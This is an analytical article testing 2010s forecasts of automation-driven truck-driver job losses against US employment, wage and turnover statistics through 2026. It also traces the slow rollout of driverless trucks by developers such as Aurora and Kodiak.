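# How 2010s forecasts of truck-driver job losses compare with the employment and wage record

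## Who counts as a truck driver, and how a forecast can be checked

Truck driving is one of the largest occupations in the United States, and during the 2010s it attracted two forecasts that seem to contradict each other. Journalists, banks and some economists expected self-driving trucks to eliminate hundreds of thousands or even millions of driving jobs, while the trucking industry expected a shortage of people willing to drive over the same years. In April 2016, Stanford Law School's *Autonomous Tech Could Make Driving Semi-Trucks Even Less Fun* reported the industry's estimate that it would have to hire 890,000 new drivers in the next decade. Later that year, the trucking newspaper Transport Topics published *Robots Could Replace 1.7 Million American Truckers in the Next Decade*.

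The decade is now up, so it ought to be easy to see who was right. One difficulty is that 890,000 is a number of hires and 1.7 million is a number of jobs. Trucking has to recruit constantly because drivers retire or move to other work, and a large hiring figure therefore reveals little about whether employment will rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, a page in the US government's career handbook, has about 237,600 openings a year from 2024 to 2034, or nearly 2.4 million in all, alongside a net gain of only 89,300 jobs. With replacement needs on that scale, employment could fall by a million and trucking would still have to find more than a million new people. Both forecasts could have come true. (The industry also claimed that it could not find its recruits, which is a separate argument.)

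### The three codes behind "3.5 million truckers"

The word "trucker" is also a difficulty. Federal statisticians group three numbered occupation codes under one heading, "driver/sales workers and truck drivers".

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines heavy truck drivers (53-3032) as people who drive a tractor-trailer or a truck with a capacity of at least 26,001 pounds, a job that requires a commercial driver's license. The category includes tow-truck drivers but not garbage-truck drivers. Light truck drivers (53-3033) carry parcels and small shipments in vans and smaller trucks, mostly around one city or region. Driver/sales workers (53-3031) sell or deliver goods along a route, and O*NET OnLine, the federal database of occupations, lists "Pizza Delivery Driver" among the job titles on its *Driver/Sales Workers* page.

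The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 2,062,040 heavy truck drivers, 983,300 light truck drivers and 409,180 driver/sales workers for May 2025. Heavy truck drivers are about 60% of the combined 3,454,520.

This is how the survey arrives at the familiar "3.5 million truckers", though the figure was in circulation well before then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of Truckers at All-Time High* (2019) took "more than 3.5 million" from a table for the combined group, which includes people who deliver pizzas. The American Trucking Associations, the main lobby for trucking companies, also used 3.5 million, and The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, repeated it in a story about autonomous trucks. The figure is misleading in that story because a truck that can drive itself on an interstate does not affect pizza delivery jobs.

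The industry's own documents define truck drivers more carefully than the journalism does. A footnote to the American Trucking Associations' shortage report (2020) limits the term to drivers of Class 8 tractor-trailers, the heaviest class, and calls them a subset of the 3.5 million. Steel Market Update's (2018) summary of the association's statistical yearbook also lists 1.7 million heavy and tractor-trailer drivers separately. In *Truck-Driving Jobs*, Gittleman and Monaco (2020) cited the misread codes as part of their case against forecasts of mass job loss.

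Adding to the confusion, a different sum gives nearly the same total. Transport Topics counted 1.7 million truckers and "another 1.7 million drivers of taxis, buses and delivery vehicles", or 3.4 million people, many of whom do not drive a truck of any kind.

Suppose a forecaster in the late 2010s had predicted that automation would remove half of all truck-driving jobs. The number of jobs at risk would have depended on the group in the forecaster's head:

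| Group | Size | Half the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All three codes, self-employed included | about 3,500,000 | 1,750,000 |
| All three codes, employees only, May 2016 | 2,989,540 | 1,495,000 |
| Heavy truck drivers, employees only, May 2016 | 1,704,520 | 852,000 |
| Heavy truck drivers employed by for-hire trucking firms, May 2023 | 917,010 | 459,000 |

The first figure is nearly four times the last, with no change in assumptions about the technology. The 2016 rows come from a yearly Bureau of Labor Statistics series. Depending on the figure used, a loss of 1.7 million jobs would have meant just under half of the 3.5 million or every heavy truck driver on an American payroll.

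### The parts of the industry

Heavy truck drivers do different kinds of work. Many forecasts were based on the long-haul truckload driver, who takes a full trailer for one customer over a long distance, mostly on highways, and may be away from home for weeks. Less-than-truckload carriers instead collect smaller shipments from many customers, combine them at terminals, and run the combined trailers between terminals on regular schedules. Drivers also leave these jobs at very different rates. An industry figure published by the Kansas Department of Transportation put turnover at less-than-truckload carriers at 11 percent in 2013, while in 2016 the industry's chief economist put it at more than 90 percent in long-haul trucking.

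Some companies in other businesses, such as supermarket chains and concrete makers, run their own trucks, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Freight Facts and Figures 2013* (2013) notes that many drivers work for such firms. Only 40 percent of heavy truck drivers' jobs in 2024 were in truck transportation, the for-hire industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Wholesalers had 12 percent, manufacturers 7 percent and construction firms 6 percent. Many of these drivers also handle goods or equipment at each stop.

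Owner-operators buy or lease a truck and go into business for themselves. Their number is uncertain. According to the same federal page, 7 percent of heavy truck drivers, or roughly 156,000 people, are self-employed. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 587,000 trucking businesses without employees in 2016, about 352,000 of them in long-distance work. Definitions probably explain part of the gap. A business count includes people who haul freight for only part of the year, and labor statistics can count an owner who has incorporated as an employee of his own company. The uncertainty mainly affects long-haul work, which was the main focus of the forecasts.

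Carriers usually pay long-haul drivers by the mile, or sometimes with a share of what the load earns (American Trucking Associations, 2020). The highway miles that a driverless truck would take over are therefore the miles these drivers are paid for. Pay by the mile also makes the wage record harder to interpret. Federal statisticians convert between hourly and annual pay by assuming a working year of 2,080 hours, or forty hours a week, but almost half of truckers work longer than that. For a driver who works sixty hours a week, the published hourly and annual wages cannot both be right.

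There is no solid answer to how many drivers are long-haul. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook, most tractor-trailer drivers are. Gittleman and Monaco, who both worked at the bureau, concluded that only a minority of trucking jobs are long-haul, and *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reported that the two had found no reliable data on which drivers do which kind of haul. Some of the disagreement may come from wording, since the handbook's definition of long-haul seems to include any intercity route. Gittleman and Monaco's claim is better supported, because they at least used a survey of how far trucks travel, while the handbook gives no count.

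### What each statistic covers

Anyone checking a forecast has four main series to choose from, all of them from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Series | What it counts | Whom it leaves out | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Wage jobs by occupation, yearly | The self-employed, most farm workers, household workers | 2,062,040 heavy truck drivers, May 2025 |
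| Truck transportation payrolls | Everyone employed by for-hire trucking firms, monthly | The self-employed, and drivers in other companies' fleets | 1,609,800 employees, April 2025 |
| Household survey | People by main job, self-employed included, monthly | Second jobs; it has no separate line for heavy trucks | about 3.58 million in the three codes, 2025 |
| Projections base | Jobs by occupation, self-employed included, yearly | No large group, but it does not separate long-haul from local drivers | 2,235,100 heavy truck drivers, 2024 |

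OEWS fits most of the forecasts best because it counts heavy truck drivers separately, but it is slow to show changes. Each yearly estimate pools three years of employer responses, so the May 2025 estimate still includes responses from November 2022. If carriers had replaced many drivers in early 2025, that estimate would have shown only part of the change.

News stories rely on payroll figures because they come out every month, but often misdescribe them. Truck Driver News' *Truck Driver Jobs* (2025) presented the truck transportation payroll total of 1,609,800 people as the number of truck-driver jobs. That total includes mechanics, managers and dispatchers, and in May 2023 heavy truck drivers made up only 58 percent of the industry's employees. If a trucking firm automated its billing office and cut staff there, this measure would wrongly show a loss of truck-driver jobs. The statisticians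 also revise the series every year, so a forecast check is hard to repeat unless it specifies which version it used. Some revisions are large, including the one Kingston covered in *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs*.

The household survey is the only one of the four that asks workers instead of employers, and it is the best place to look for owner-operators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 averages, which lack October because of the government shutdown, show 3,738,000 people in the three driver codes, 155,000 of them unemployed. The survey groups heavy-truck drivers with van and pizza-delivery drivers, and it assigns unemployed people to the last job they held. A driver who loses his job to a machine is therefore counted as an unemployed truck driver while he looks for work, but not after he takes a warehouse job. Low unemployment among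 truck drivers is thus weak evidence that nobody has permanently lost a driving job.

The survey's earnings figures cover an even smaller group, 2,776,000 full-time wage and salary workers, according to *Employed full time*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data library.

The projections base is the starting count for the bureau's ten-year projections. It counts jobs, so a person with two driving jobs appears twice. It is larger than the OEWS count mostly because it includes the self-employed. Comparing the 2024 projections base with the OEWS figure for May 2025 would show a loss of about 173,000 heavy truck jobs in a year, but most of that difference would come from leaving out the self-employed.

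### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast can be checked if it includes a group, a quantity, a date and a condition. Many of the trucking forecasts lack at least one of these.

A forecast of job losses can be checked only if someone counts the workers it covers. Automotive IQ's *Will self-driving trucks herald in a new social order?* reported a forecast by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, that automation would eliminate up to 70 percent of 6.4 million long-haul jobs by 2030. That figure includes jobs in Europe as well as the United States, so US data can test at most part of the forecast.

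Words like "could" and "at risk" are the usual reason a forecast's number is hard to check. If robots "could replace" 1.7 million truckers, then no outcome between zero and 1.7 million contradicts the claim. Skeptics' claims can be just as hard to check. Monaco told FleetOwner that the number of affected drivers was not the 2 to 3 million often seen in the media but could not give an exact figure, which is an honest answer that rules out very little.

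A date turns a possibility into a prediction. "Within a decade", written in 2016, fell due in 2026. "Eventually" never falls due.

A forecast's condition is whatever it assumes will happen first. In 2018 Uber, which was then developing self-driving trucks, published a scenario that Supply Chain Digest described. Once a million such trucks were on the highways, close to a million jobs would shift from long haul to local haul, and cheaper freight would create about 400,000 more. If the million trucks never arrive, the scenario has not been tested, so it has not failed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections are also conditional. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) describes them as what would happen under stated assumptions, including full employment in the final year and technical progress at its historical pace, rather than as forecasts of the future.

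Before comparing a forecast with the record, we also need to establish whether it concerns exposure, displacement or net employment. These are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows how much they can differ.

A hypothetical country has 100,000 heavy truck drivers, 40,000 on long-haul routes and 60,000 on local ones. Long-haul drivers spend 80 percent of their hours on highways, and local drivers spend 10 percent. Engineers build a truck that can drive itself only on highways. Such trucks could do the work of 32,000 long-haul drivers and 6,000 local drivers, so the occupation's exposure is 38 percent. Ten years later, carriers have bought enough of them to cover a quarter of long-haul highway hours. The trucks now do the work of 8,000 drivers, so displacement is 8 percent. Cheaper freight and the need to move trailers between highway terminals and customers have added 5,000 local jobs,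 and ordinary economic growth has added 7,000. The country ends the decade with 104,000 drivers, a net gain of 4 percent.

In this example, forecasts of 38 percent, 8 percent and plus 4 percent would all have been right, because they measured different things. The 38 percent figure measured exposure, so a newspaper that reported it as "38 percent of truckers to lose their jobs" would have been badly wrong. There may also have been no dismissals, because drivers leave the occupation so often that carriers could cut 8,000 jobs by not replacing those who left.

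Employment figures alone cannot show whether automation has displaced drivers. In this example, someone who saw only the totals, 100,000 and then 104,000, would conclude that automation had no effect, when it had taken 8,000 jobs. If freight had slumped in a country with no driverless trucks, the same person might have blamed automation for the fall in jobs. The figures have to be compared with a count of the driverless trucks in use. Where that count is close to zero, a drop in driving jobs has some other cause.

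## Employment, pay and turnover of truck drivers from 2013 to 2026

U.S. employers had 1,585,300 heavy truck drivers on their payrolls in May 2013 and 2,062,040 in May 2025, a rise of 30 percent. Drivers' pay rose somewhat faster than prices. These figures show nothing like the mass job losses that were forecast, but part of the growth was recovery from the 2008 recession, and trucking firms have cut jobs since late 2022.

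The table gives the OEWS figures. The column in 2025 dollars adjusts for inflation using the consumer price index. The last column compares drivers' median hourly wage with the median for all employees in the survey.

| May | Heavy truck drivers | Drivers per 1,000 jobs | Median annual pay | Median in 2025 dollars | Drivers' lead over the median employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,693,590 | 12.6 | $36,220 | $55,990 | 15% |
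| 2011 | 1,508,620 | 11.8 | $37,930 | $53,960 | 10% |
| 2013 | 1,585,300 | 12.0 | mean only: $40,940 | – | – |
| 2015 | 1,678,280 | 12.2 | $40,260 | $54,420 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,044,400 | 13.5 | $54,320 | $57,420 | 13% |
| 2025 | 2,062,040 | 13.3 | $58,640 | $58,640 | 15% |

### How much the starting year matters

The 2008 recession hit truck driving harder than most work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,693,590 heavy truck drivers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and 1,508,620 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. Truck driving lost 185,000 jobs, or 11 percent, while total employment fell by less than 5 percent. Growth measured from 2011 therefore starts near a low point.

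| Starting year | Growth in heavy truck drivers to May 2025 | Growth in all jobs to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 21.8% | 15.7% |
| 2011 | 36.7% | 21.2% |
| 2013 | 30.1% | 17.3% |
| 2015 | 22.9% | 12.8% |

Employers added 553,000 driving jobs between 2011 and 2025, but a third of these made up for jobs lost since 2007. The share is 23 percent if the count starts from 2013, the year covered by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages for Truck Drivers in Selected Metropolitan Areas* (2014). By May 2015, the occupation was only 15,000 jobs short of its 2007 level (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015*). That makes 2015 the fairest base for measuring growth, and it also falls just before the forecasts of 2016 and 2017.

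From 2015 to 2025, the number of heavy truck drivers grew by about 2.1 percent a year, while total employment grew by 1.2 percent a year. If drivers had kept their 2015 share of American jobs, there would have been about 1,890,000 of them in 2025. The actual number was about 170,000 higher.

Nearly all of the growth came before 2023. Over the next two years the number of drivers rose by 17,640, less than 1 percent, while total employment rose by 2.4 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives its 2023 estimate a standard error of 0.7 percent, or about 14,000 jobs, so the rise could easily be sampling noise, and it is safer to describe driver employment as flat since 2023.

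### Two breaks in the series

The survey changed in two ways between 2015 and 2023, and either change could have inflated the growth.

One was a 2018 revision of the occupation codes, which the survey phased in with its estimates for 2019 to 2021. The current definition of a heavy truck driver explicitly includes tow-truck drivers, whom the 2015 definition did not mention. The effect on the count looks small. Most towing companies belong to an industry called support activities for road transportation, where employers had 38,240 heavy truck drivers in 2015 and 50,760 in 2023. Even if the new definition caused that whole increase, it would explain 12,520 of the 366,120 jobs added over the eight years, or about 3 percent. The true share could be higher, because some tow-truck drivers work for repair shops and other businesses. The effect on pay is even smaller. Drivers in that industry earned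 less than the rest, and leaving them out would raise the 2023 average by about eight cents an hour.

The other change, which came with the May 2021 estimates, is harder to assess. Until then the Bureau of Labor Statistics had scaled up the answers of the employers who responded. It now models every employer whose answers it lacks, according to the technical note to its *Occupational Employment and Wages — May 2025* (2026). For each one it usually picks the ten most similar employers that did respond, matching on industry, area, ownership, size and date of response. It assumes that the missing employer has a similar mix of occupations and wages, giving the closest matches the most weight, and applies that mix to the employer's actual headcount from unemployment-insurance records.

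Pooling three years of responses delays changes in the survey's estimates of the mix of occupations, but not in its headcounts. A drop in a carrier's total employment therefore shows up quickly, while automation shows up slowly if the carrier keeps its headcount and replaces drivers with remote supervisors and technicians.

### Pay

Median annual pay for heavy truck drivers rose 46 percent, from $40,260 in May 2015 to $58,640 in May 2025. Consumer prices rose 35 percent over the same period, so the real gain was about 8 percent, or less than 1 percent a year. From 2007 to 2025 the real gain was only 5 percent, because drivers' pay fell behind prices during the recession and had not caught up by 2015.

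Median hourly pay for all employees rose 41 percent, from $17.40 in 2015 to $24.51 in 2025, compared with 46 percent for drivers. In 2007 the median driver earned 15 percent more per hour than the median employee. That lead shrank to 10 percent after the recession and has since returned to 15 percent. This pay record is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines were already replacing drivers on a large scale. It also gives little sign that employers were bidding desperately for drivers.

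The pay comparison depends a little on the measure. Between 2015 and 2025, average pay rose by 40 percent for heavy truck drivers and by 44 percent for all employees, because very high earners pull up the general average. Light truck drivers are a closer comparison, and average pay for both heavy and light truck drivers rose by 46 percent between 2013 and 2025.

The gains went mostly to the worst-paid drivers:

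| Heavy truck drivers' annual pay | May 2015 | May 2023 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth earned less than | $26,240 | $37,440 | +43% | +12% |
| Median | $40,260 | $54,320 | +35% | +5% |
| Highest-paid tenth earned more than | $62,010 | $76,780 | +24% | –3% |

After inflation, pay near the top of the scale therefore fell over those eight years, while pay at the bottom rose. The change in method may account for some of this narrowing, but probably not all of it, because the top and bottom rows differ so much.

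These figures exclude overtime and bonuses unrelated to production, so they probably omit the sign-on bonuses carriers use to attract recruits. The annual figures also assume a forty-hour week, so they are a better guide to the change in long-haul drivers' pay than to its level.

Average hourly earnings in the trucking industry kept rising after the freight boom ended, but growth slowed from 4.2 percent in the year to February 2024 to about 2.3 percent a year over the next two years. FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs running at an 8-year low* reported that non-supervisory employees, a group that includes mechanics and clerks as well as drivers, earned an average of $29.30 in February 2023, $30.53 in February 2024 and $31.94 in February 2026.

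### Why trucking firms shrank while the occupation did not

Truck transportation payrolls, which cover only for-hire trucking firms, follow a very different path. Overdrive's *Employment report* gave 1,455,500 jobs for November 2015. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation* has 1,471,300 for October 2026, a preliminary figure. The 2015 number was a first estimate, so the comparison is rough, but it amounts to growth of about 1 percent in eleven years. Between those dates payrolls climbed to a record of 1,588,600 in October 2022, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *August 2026 U.S. Transportation Sector Unemployment* (2026), and then fell by more than 7 percent. (The April 2025 figure that Truck Driver News gave cannot belong to this series as it now stands, because it is above the all-time record.)

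OEWS reports driver employment by industry, which shows where the occupation grew. For-hire trucking consists of general freight and specialized freight, so the table's figures for the earlier years are the sum of the two.

| May | Heavy truck drivers at for-hire trucking firms | Heavy truck drivers at all other employers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 822,620 | 870,970 |
| 2011 | 761,850 | 746,770 |
| 2015 | 848,640 | 829,640 |
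| 2023 | 917,010 | 1,127,390 |
| 2025 | 900,880 | 1,161,160 |

Between 2015 and 2025, for-hire firms added 52,000 heavy truck drivers, an increase of 6 percent, while other employers added 332,000, an increase of 40 percent. So 86 percent of the growth happened outside the for-hire industry, which is what most people mean by trucking. After 2023, for-hire firms lost 16,000 drivers and other employers gained 34,000, so the total barely changed. Trucking payrolls can therefore fall while the number of truck drivers stays steady.

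Courier and express delivery companies employed 26,920 heavy truck drivers in 2015 and 88,620 in 2023. Warehousing firms employed 83,770 in 2023, at least twice as many as in 2015, when they had too few to be among the five largest employers listed in the survey. Online shopping expands both kinds of business. The number of light truck drivers, whose work includes delivering parcels to homes, also rose, from 776,930 in 2013 to 983,300 in 2025.

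The tripling at courier companies in eight years is suspiciously large, and some of it may reflect how employers, or the new estimation method, sort delivery drivers between the heavy and light codes. Household surveys also suggest slower growth than OEWS. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household count for the three driver codes in 2025 was barely above the 3.5 million that the U.S. Census Bureau reported in 2019 from a different household survey. In OEWS, employment in the same three codes grew by 16 percent between 2016 and 2025. The surveys differ in what they count, and a fall in self-employment could explain the gap. Still, the 23 percent growth in heavy truck drivers since 2015 is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, and none of the sources points to a collapse in employment.

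### What caused the fall after 2022

Trucking payrolls are prone to slumps. In yearly figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees*, the industry's employment fell 6 percent from 2000 to 2003, from 1,450,000 to 1,366,000, and 13 percent from 2007 to 2009, from 1,476,000 to 1,291,000. Both declines happened before driverless trucks were for sale. The latest decline, from October 2022 to a low of 1,464,100 in March 2026, was between those two in size, at 124,500 jobs, or 8 percent.

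Land Line's *New data shows a purge of truck drivers on the road* (2026) attributed the loss of drivers mostly to a freight recession of nearly four years. High freight rates after the pandemic drew in new carriers and drivers, who then competed for too little freight and drove rates down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity figures fit this account. Trucking firms increased their labor input by about 9 percent over 2021 and 2022, while their output rose by about 4 percent. Over the next two years they cut labor by 7 percent as output fell by 4 percent. By the end of 2024 both were within about 1 percent of their 2020 levels.

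If driverless trucks had been replacing drivers on any scale, carriers would have moved more freight for each hour their employees worked. Output per hour fell by 1.3 percent in 2021, 2.7 percent in 2022 and 0.5 percent in 2023, then rose by 3.9 percent in 2024. The 2024 rise alone could look like a result of automation, but output per hour fell by almost 1 percent over the four years. Carriers had hired too many people in the boom and cut back in the slump, and far too few driverless trucks were in service to explain job losses on this scale.

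Yellow, a large less-than-truckload carrier, closed in the summer of 2023. Trucking payrolls fell by 30,700 that August, according to FreightWaves' *Monthly trucking employment report*, and rose by 14,000 in September as other carriers took up some of the lost work. Land Line attributed most of the 50,000 or so jobs lost in 2023 to the collapse, which seems too strong. Subtracting the September gain from the August loss leaves roughly 17,000 jobs attributable to Yellow, a third of the year's losses and about an eighth of the whole decline. The collapse also cannot explain why payrolls fell by another 41,000 in 2024 and 28,000 in 2025.

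**License and language enforcement.** In June 2025, roadside inspectors began taking drivers out of service if their English did not meet the federal standard. In September, the Department of Transportation restricted non-domiciled commercial licenses, which states issue mainly to foreign nationals who have permission to work but are not permanent residents. According to Land Line, the government said its new policies could displace up to 200,000 drivers.

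Most of the decline came too early for enforcement to be the cause. About 94,000 of the 122,000 payroll jobs eventually lost were gone by the end of 2024. Land Line wrote that enforcement might explain some of the 2025 losses but not the larger losses in 2024. The payroll count stopped falling after the rules took effect. It was about 1,467,000 in December 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Truck Transportation* shows it between 1,464,300 and 1,469,200 from January to May 2026.

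But payroll figures leave out owner-operators, so they are a poor measure of this effect. Mazen Danaf, the principal economist at the freight broker Uber Freight, told FreightWaves in spring 2026 that the market was still losing drivers because of tighter regulation, and that rising fuel costs were squeezing small carriers. Aaron Terrazas, an independent economist, argued in the same article that the trend would look worse with self-employed truckers included. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly index *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing* does include self-employed truckers who have not incorporated. It fell from 109.6 in 2022 to 102.2 in 2025 (2017 = 100), a drop of just under 7 percent. Payrolls fell by a similar amount, so the index gives Terrazas little support up to 2025. It does not show what happened in 2026, when diesel prices rose sharply.

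Every February the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its monthly employment estimates against fuller records. Kingston reported that the February 2026 correction cut the trucking figure for December 2025 by 46,400 jobs, to 1,466,900. This raised the estimated loss since the industry's peak from 75,000 jobs to about 122,000. The correction also moved the peak from July to October 2022, which is why older articles give the earlier month.

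The revision corrected estimates that had been too high throughout the slump, and the revisions of the two previous years had also been downward. In mid-2025 FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs up year over year for first time since 2023* reported that trucking employment had passed its level of a year before. The revised losses for 2024 and 2025 are inconsistent with that gain. The October 2026 figure is still subject to revision in February.

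The cuts also seem to have fallen more on other staff than on drivers. The 900,880 heavy truck drivers counted in 2025 made up roughly 60 percent of that spring's payrolls of about 1.49 million, up from 58 percent in 2023. The increase is small and may come from outdated survey responses, but automation of driving would lower the share.

### The tight market of late 2026

The prices carriers receive from shippers rose by about 10 percent in the three months to October 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for truck transportation, which tracks these prices, rose by 2.8 percent in August, 3.4 percent in September and 3.5 percent in October, according to preliminary figures.

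Demand alone does not seem to have been strong enough to explain this. Trucking helped raise the government's freight index for a second month in September (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Trucking helps lift US freight index for second straight month in September*), but truck tonnage fell by 1.8 percent in October (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA Truck Tonnage Index declined 1.8% in October*). The likelier cause is a shortage of trucks and drivers available at the old prices. Capacity tightened ahead of the holidays while carriers faced regulatory pressure and rising costs (Guthrie, 2026, *ACT: Capacity tightening early ahead of holiday season*). Enforcement may matter more here than it did for the job losses of 2023 and 2024.

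Carriers have been slow to respond. Trucking payrolls rose by only 5,000 between July and October, to 1,471,300. Average hourly earnings for the industry's non-supervisory employees rose less than half a percent, from $32.34 in June to $32.48 in September, while freight prices were jumping. Orders for the heaviest class of truck were 44 percent lower in October than a year earlier. Guthrie (2026) attributes the drop to uncertainty about regulation and the cost of equipment in *ACT: Final Class 8 order numbers down 44% in October y/y*. That spring, David Spencer of the freight broker Arrive Logistics told FreightWaves that one reason for carriers' caution was that many found it hard to add or even keep staff after several years of flat rates.

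The unemployment rate in the transportation sector, which includes airlines and warehouses, fell from 5.9 percent in August 2025 to 4.7 percent in August 2026. The wider economy was weaker. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and revisions removed 78,000 from the September and October totals, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The October trucking figure predates those revisions.

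### Turnover

Federal statisticians do not publish a turnover rate for truck drivers. The figures that journalists and forecasters quote come from the American Trucking Associations, which surveys carriers every quarter and groups them as truckload carriers with more than $30 million in annual revenue, smaller truckload carriers, and less-than-truckload carriers.

Average annual turnover at large truckload carriers stayed between about 80 percent and the high 90s from 2013 to 2020. It was lowest in 2016, when freight was weak and the rate fell each quarter, so the figure of more than 90 percent that the association's chief economist cited that year was soon out of date. Turnover at smaller truckload carriers was usually lower, at roughly 70 to 90 percent, and at less-than-truckload carriers it was about 8 to 14 percent throughout. Public figures for the years after 2020 are scarce, so little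 can be learned from the series about turnover during the slump that began in 2022.

The association's turnover rates tend to rise when freight is plentiful and drivers can easily find a better offer, and to fall when there is less freight. High turnover can therefore occur in a healthy job market, and a falling rate does not prove that drivers have become happier with their work.

The rate is also annualized. The association divides the number of drivers who left in a quarter by the number of driver jobs, then scales the result to a full year. If a carrier has 100 driver jobs, and 70 are held by people who stay all year while each of the other 30 changes hands three times, 90 drivers leave and turnover is 90 percent. Large truckload carriers probably look something like this, with many long-serving drivers and a steady flow of recruits who leave within months.

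The survey covers only carriers that choose to answer, and it leaves out companies in other businesses that run their own trucks. It also counts a driver who moves to another carrier as a loss, although the driver is still in the occupation. The replacement needs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections imply that drivers leave the occupation at a much lower rate, around a tenth of all heavy truck drivers a year.

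Turnover determines how quickly a carrier with driverless trucks could cut driving jobs without layoffs. At an annual turnover rate of 90 percent, a large truckload carrier loses a tenth of its drivers in about six weeks on average.

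## How far driverless trucks have come into use

Carriers have not yet had enough driverless trucks to cut jobs by using them. On July 29, 2026, Aurora Innovation, the developer that has gone furthest on public highways, had 25 trucks in operation. Only a few were the new model meant to run with nobody in the cab, according to the Transport Topics article *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (TTNews, 2026). Its competitor Kodiak AI runs trucks with no one aboard for an oilfield supplier, but at the start of December it had not yet done so on a highway.

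### The dates developers gave

In 2014 the German manufacturer Daimler demonstrated the Future Truck 2025, named for the year by which it thought such trucks could be on the road. Lockwood (2018) recalled in *Are Autonomous Trucks Job Killers?* that Daimler had rented an empty stretch of autobahn and staged the traffic on it. The truck could travel without hitting other vehicles while the driver used a tablet, but it could not pass another truck or leave the highway by itself. Engineers class this as Level 3 automation, which still needs a driver to take over, though most of the press described the truck as driving itself.

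Daimler gave up on Level 3 trucks in 2019 because a carrier would have paid for the equipment and still paid the driver. It promised Level 4 trucks, which need nobody aboard on a defined route, within a decade, meaning by 2029.

The startups moved faster. In October 2016 a truck from Otto, which Uber had just bought, carried beer for about 120 miles down a Colorado interstate while its driver sat in the sleeper berth. Uber closed its truck program less than two years later. In June 2019 Starsky Robotics ran a truck for about nine miles on Florida's Turnpike with nobody inside, but the company had shut down by the following spring. TuSimple ran a truck with nobody inside for 80 miles between Tucson and Phoenix in December 2021. Two years later, after federal investigations into its ties to a Chinese company, it said it was winding down its US business.

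Embark sent a self-driving truck from coast to coast in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The company went public in 2021 at a valuation of roughly $5 billion and was sold in 2023 for about $71 million. Also in 2023, Waymo, Google's sister company, shelved its trucks to focus on taxis. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) called the sector in those years "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects".

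| Developer | Year of the promise | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 2014 | Self-driving highway trucks, with a driver aboard, by 2025 | Dropped in 2019 |
| TuSimple | 2020 | Driverless service across the US by 2024 | Began leaving the US in December 2023 |
| Aurora | 2021 | Commercial launch in late 2023 | Launched around the start of May 2025 |
| Aurora | 2022 | Commercial launch by the end of 2024 | The same launch, about four months late |
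| Aurora | 2025 | No observer in the cab from the second quarter of 2026 | New trucks launched in July 2026 |
| Kodiak | 2025 | Driverless highway service in the second half of 2026 | Not yet launched on December 1, 2026 |
| Aurora | 2026 | More than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 | 25 trucks operating in late July |

Aurora at first missed its target dates by more than a year, and later by only a few weeks. This is partly because it is easier to predict a few months ahead than a decade ahead, and partly because Aurora stayed in business long enough to revise its dates. The job-loss forecasts of 2016 and 2017 looked about ten years ahead, and nobody in the industry had a good record of predicting that far out.

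### Aurora in Texas

By late 2024, Aurora expected to begin driverless runs in April 2025 with a single truck between Dallas and Houston, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. It did roughly that, and the first runs carried customers' freight with nobody at the wheel.

Aurora's trucks ran with nobody in the cab for a couple of weeks. Paccar, the maker of Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, had built the tractors and asked Aurora to put a person back in the cab, citing prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety, but complied.

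Aurora's mileage is hard to interpret because of the observer. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported more than 100,000 "driverless" miles by October 2025, but the observer had returned in May, so someone must have been in the cab for most of them. Although the software was driving, a truck with a paid observer aboard saves no labor. Paxton put the total at 440,000 miles by June 2026, and the same caution applies to much of that.

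To get around Paccar, Aurora bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and hired the engineering firm Roush to fit them with its equipment. *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (TTNews, 2025) gave the second quarter of 2026 as the target for running them with no one inside. Aurora launched them on July 22, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026). The new hardware costs less than the old, and Aurora designed it to last a million miles.

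Driverless truck routes have grown faster than the fleet. Aurora added a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso in late 2025. In February 2026 it said it would triple its network to ten routes after testing the road from Fort Worth to Phoenix, according to TTNews' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). Its customers include the carriers Hirschbach Motor Lines, Charger Logistics and Value Truck, and the distributor McLane.

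Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told analysts in July that the company would have 20 to 25 of the International trucks by the end of September and "a couple of hundred" trucks operating by the end of the year, roughly eight to ten times as many. Orders can also be less firm than they sound. Paxton described an agreement by Hirschbach to buy 500 Aurora-powered trucks, while Aurora (2026) described Hirschbach as "planning for" 500.

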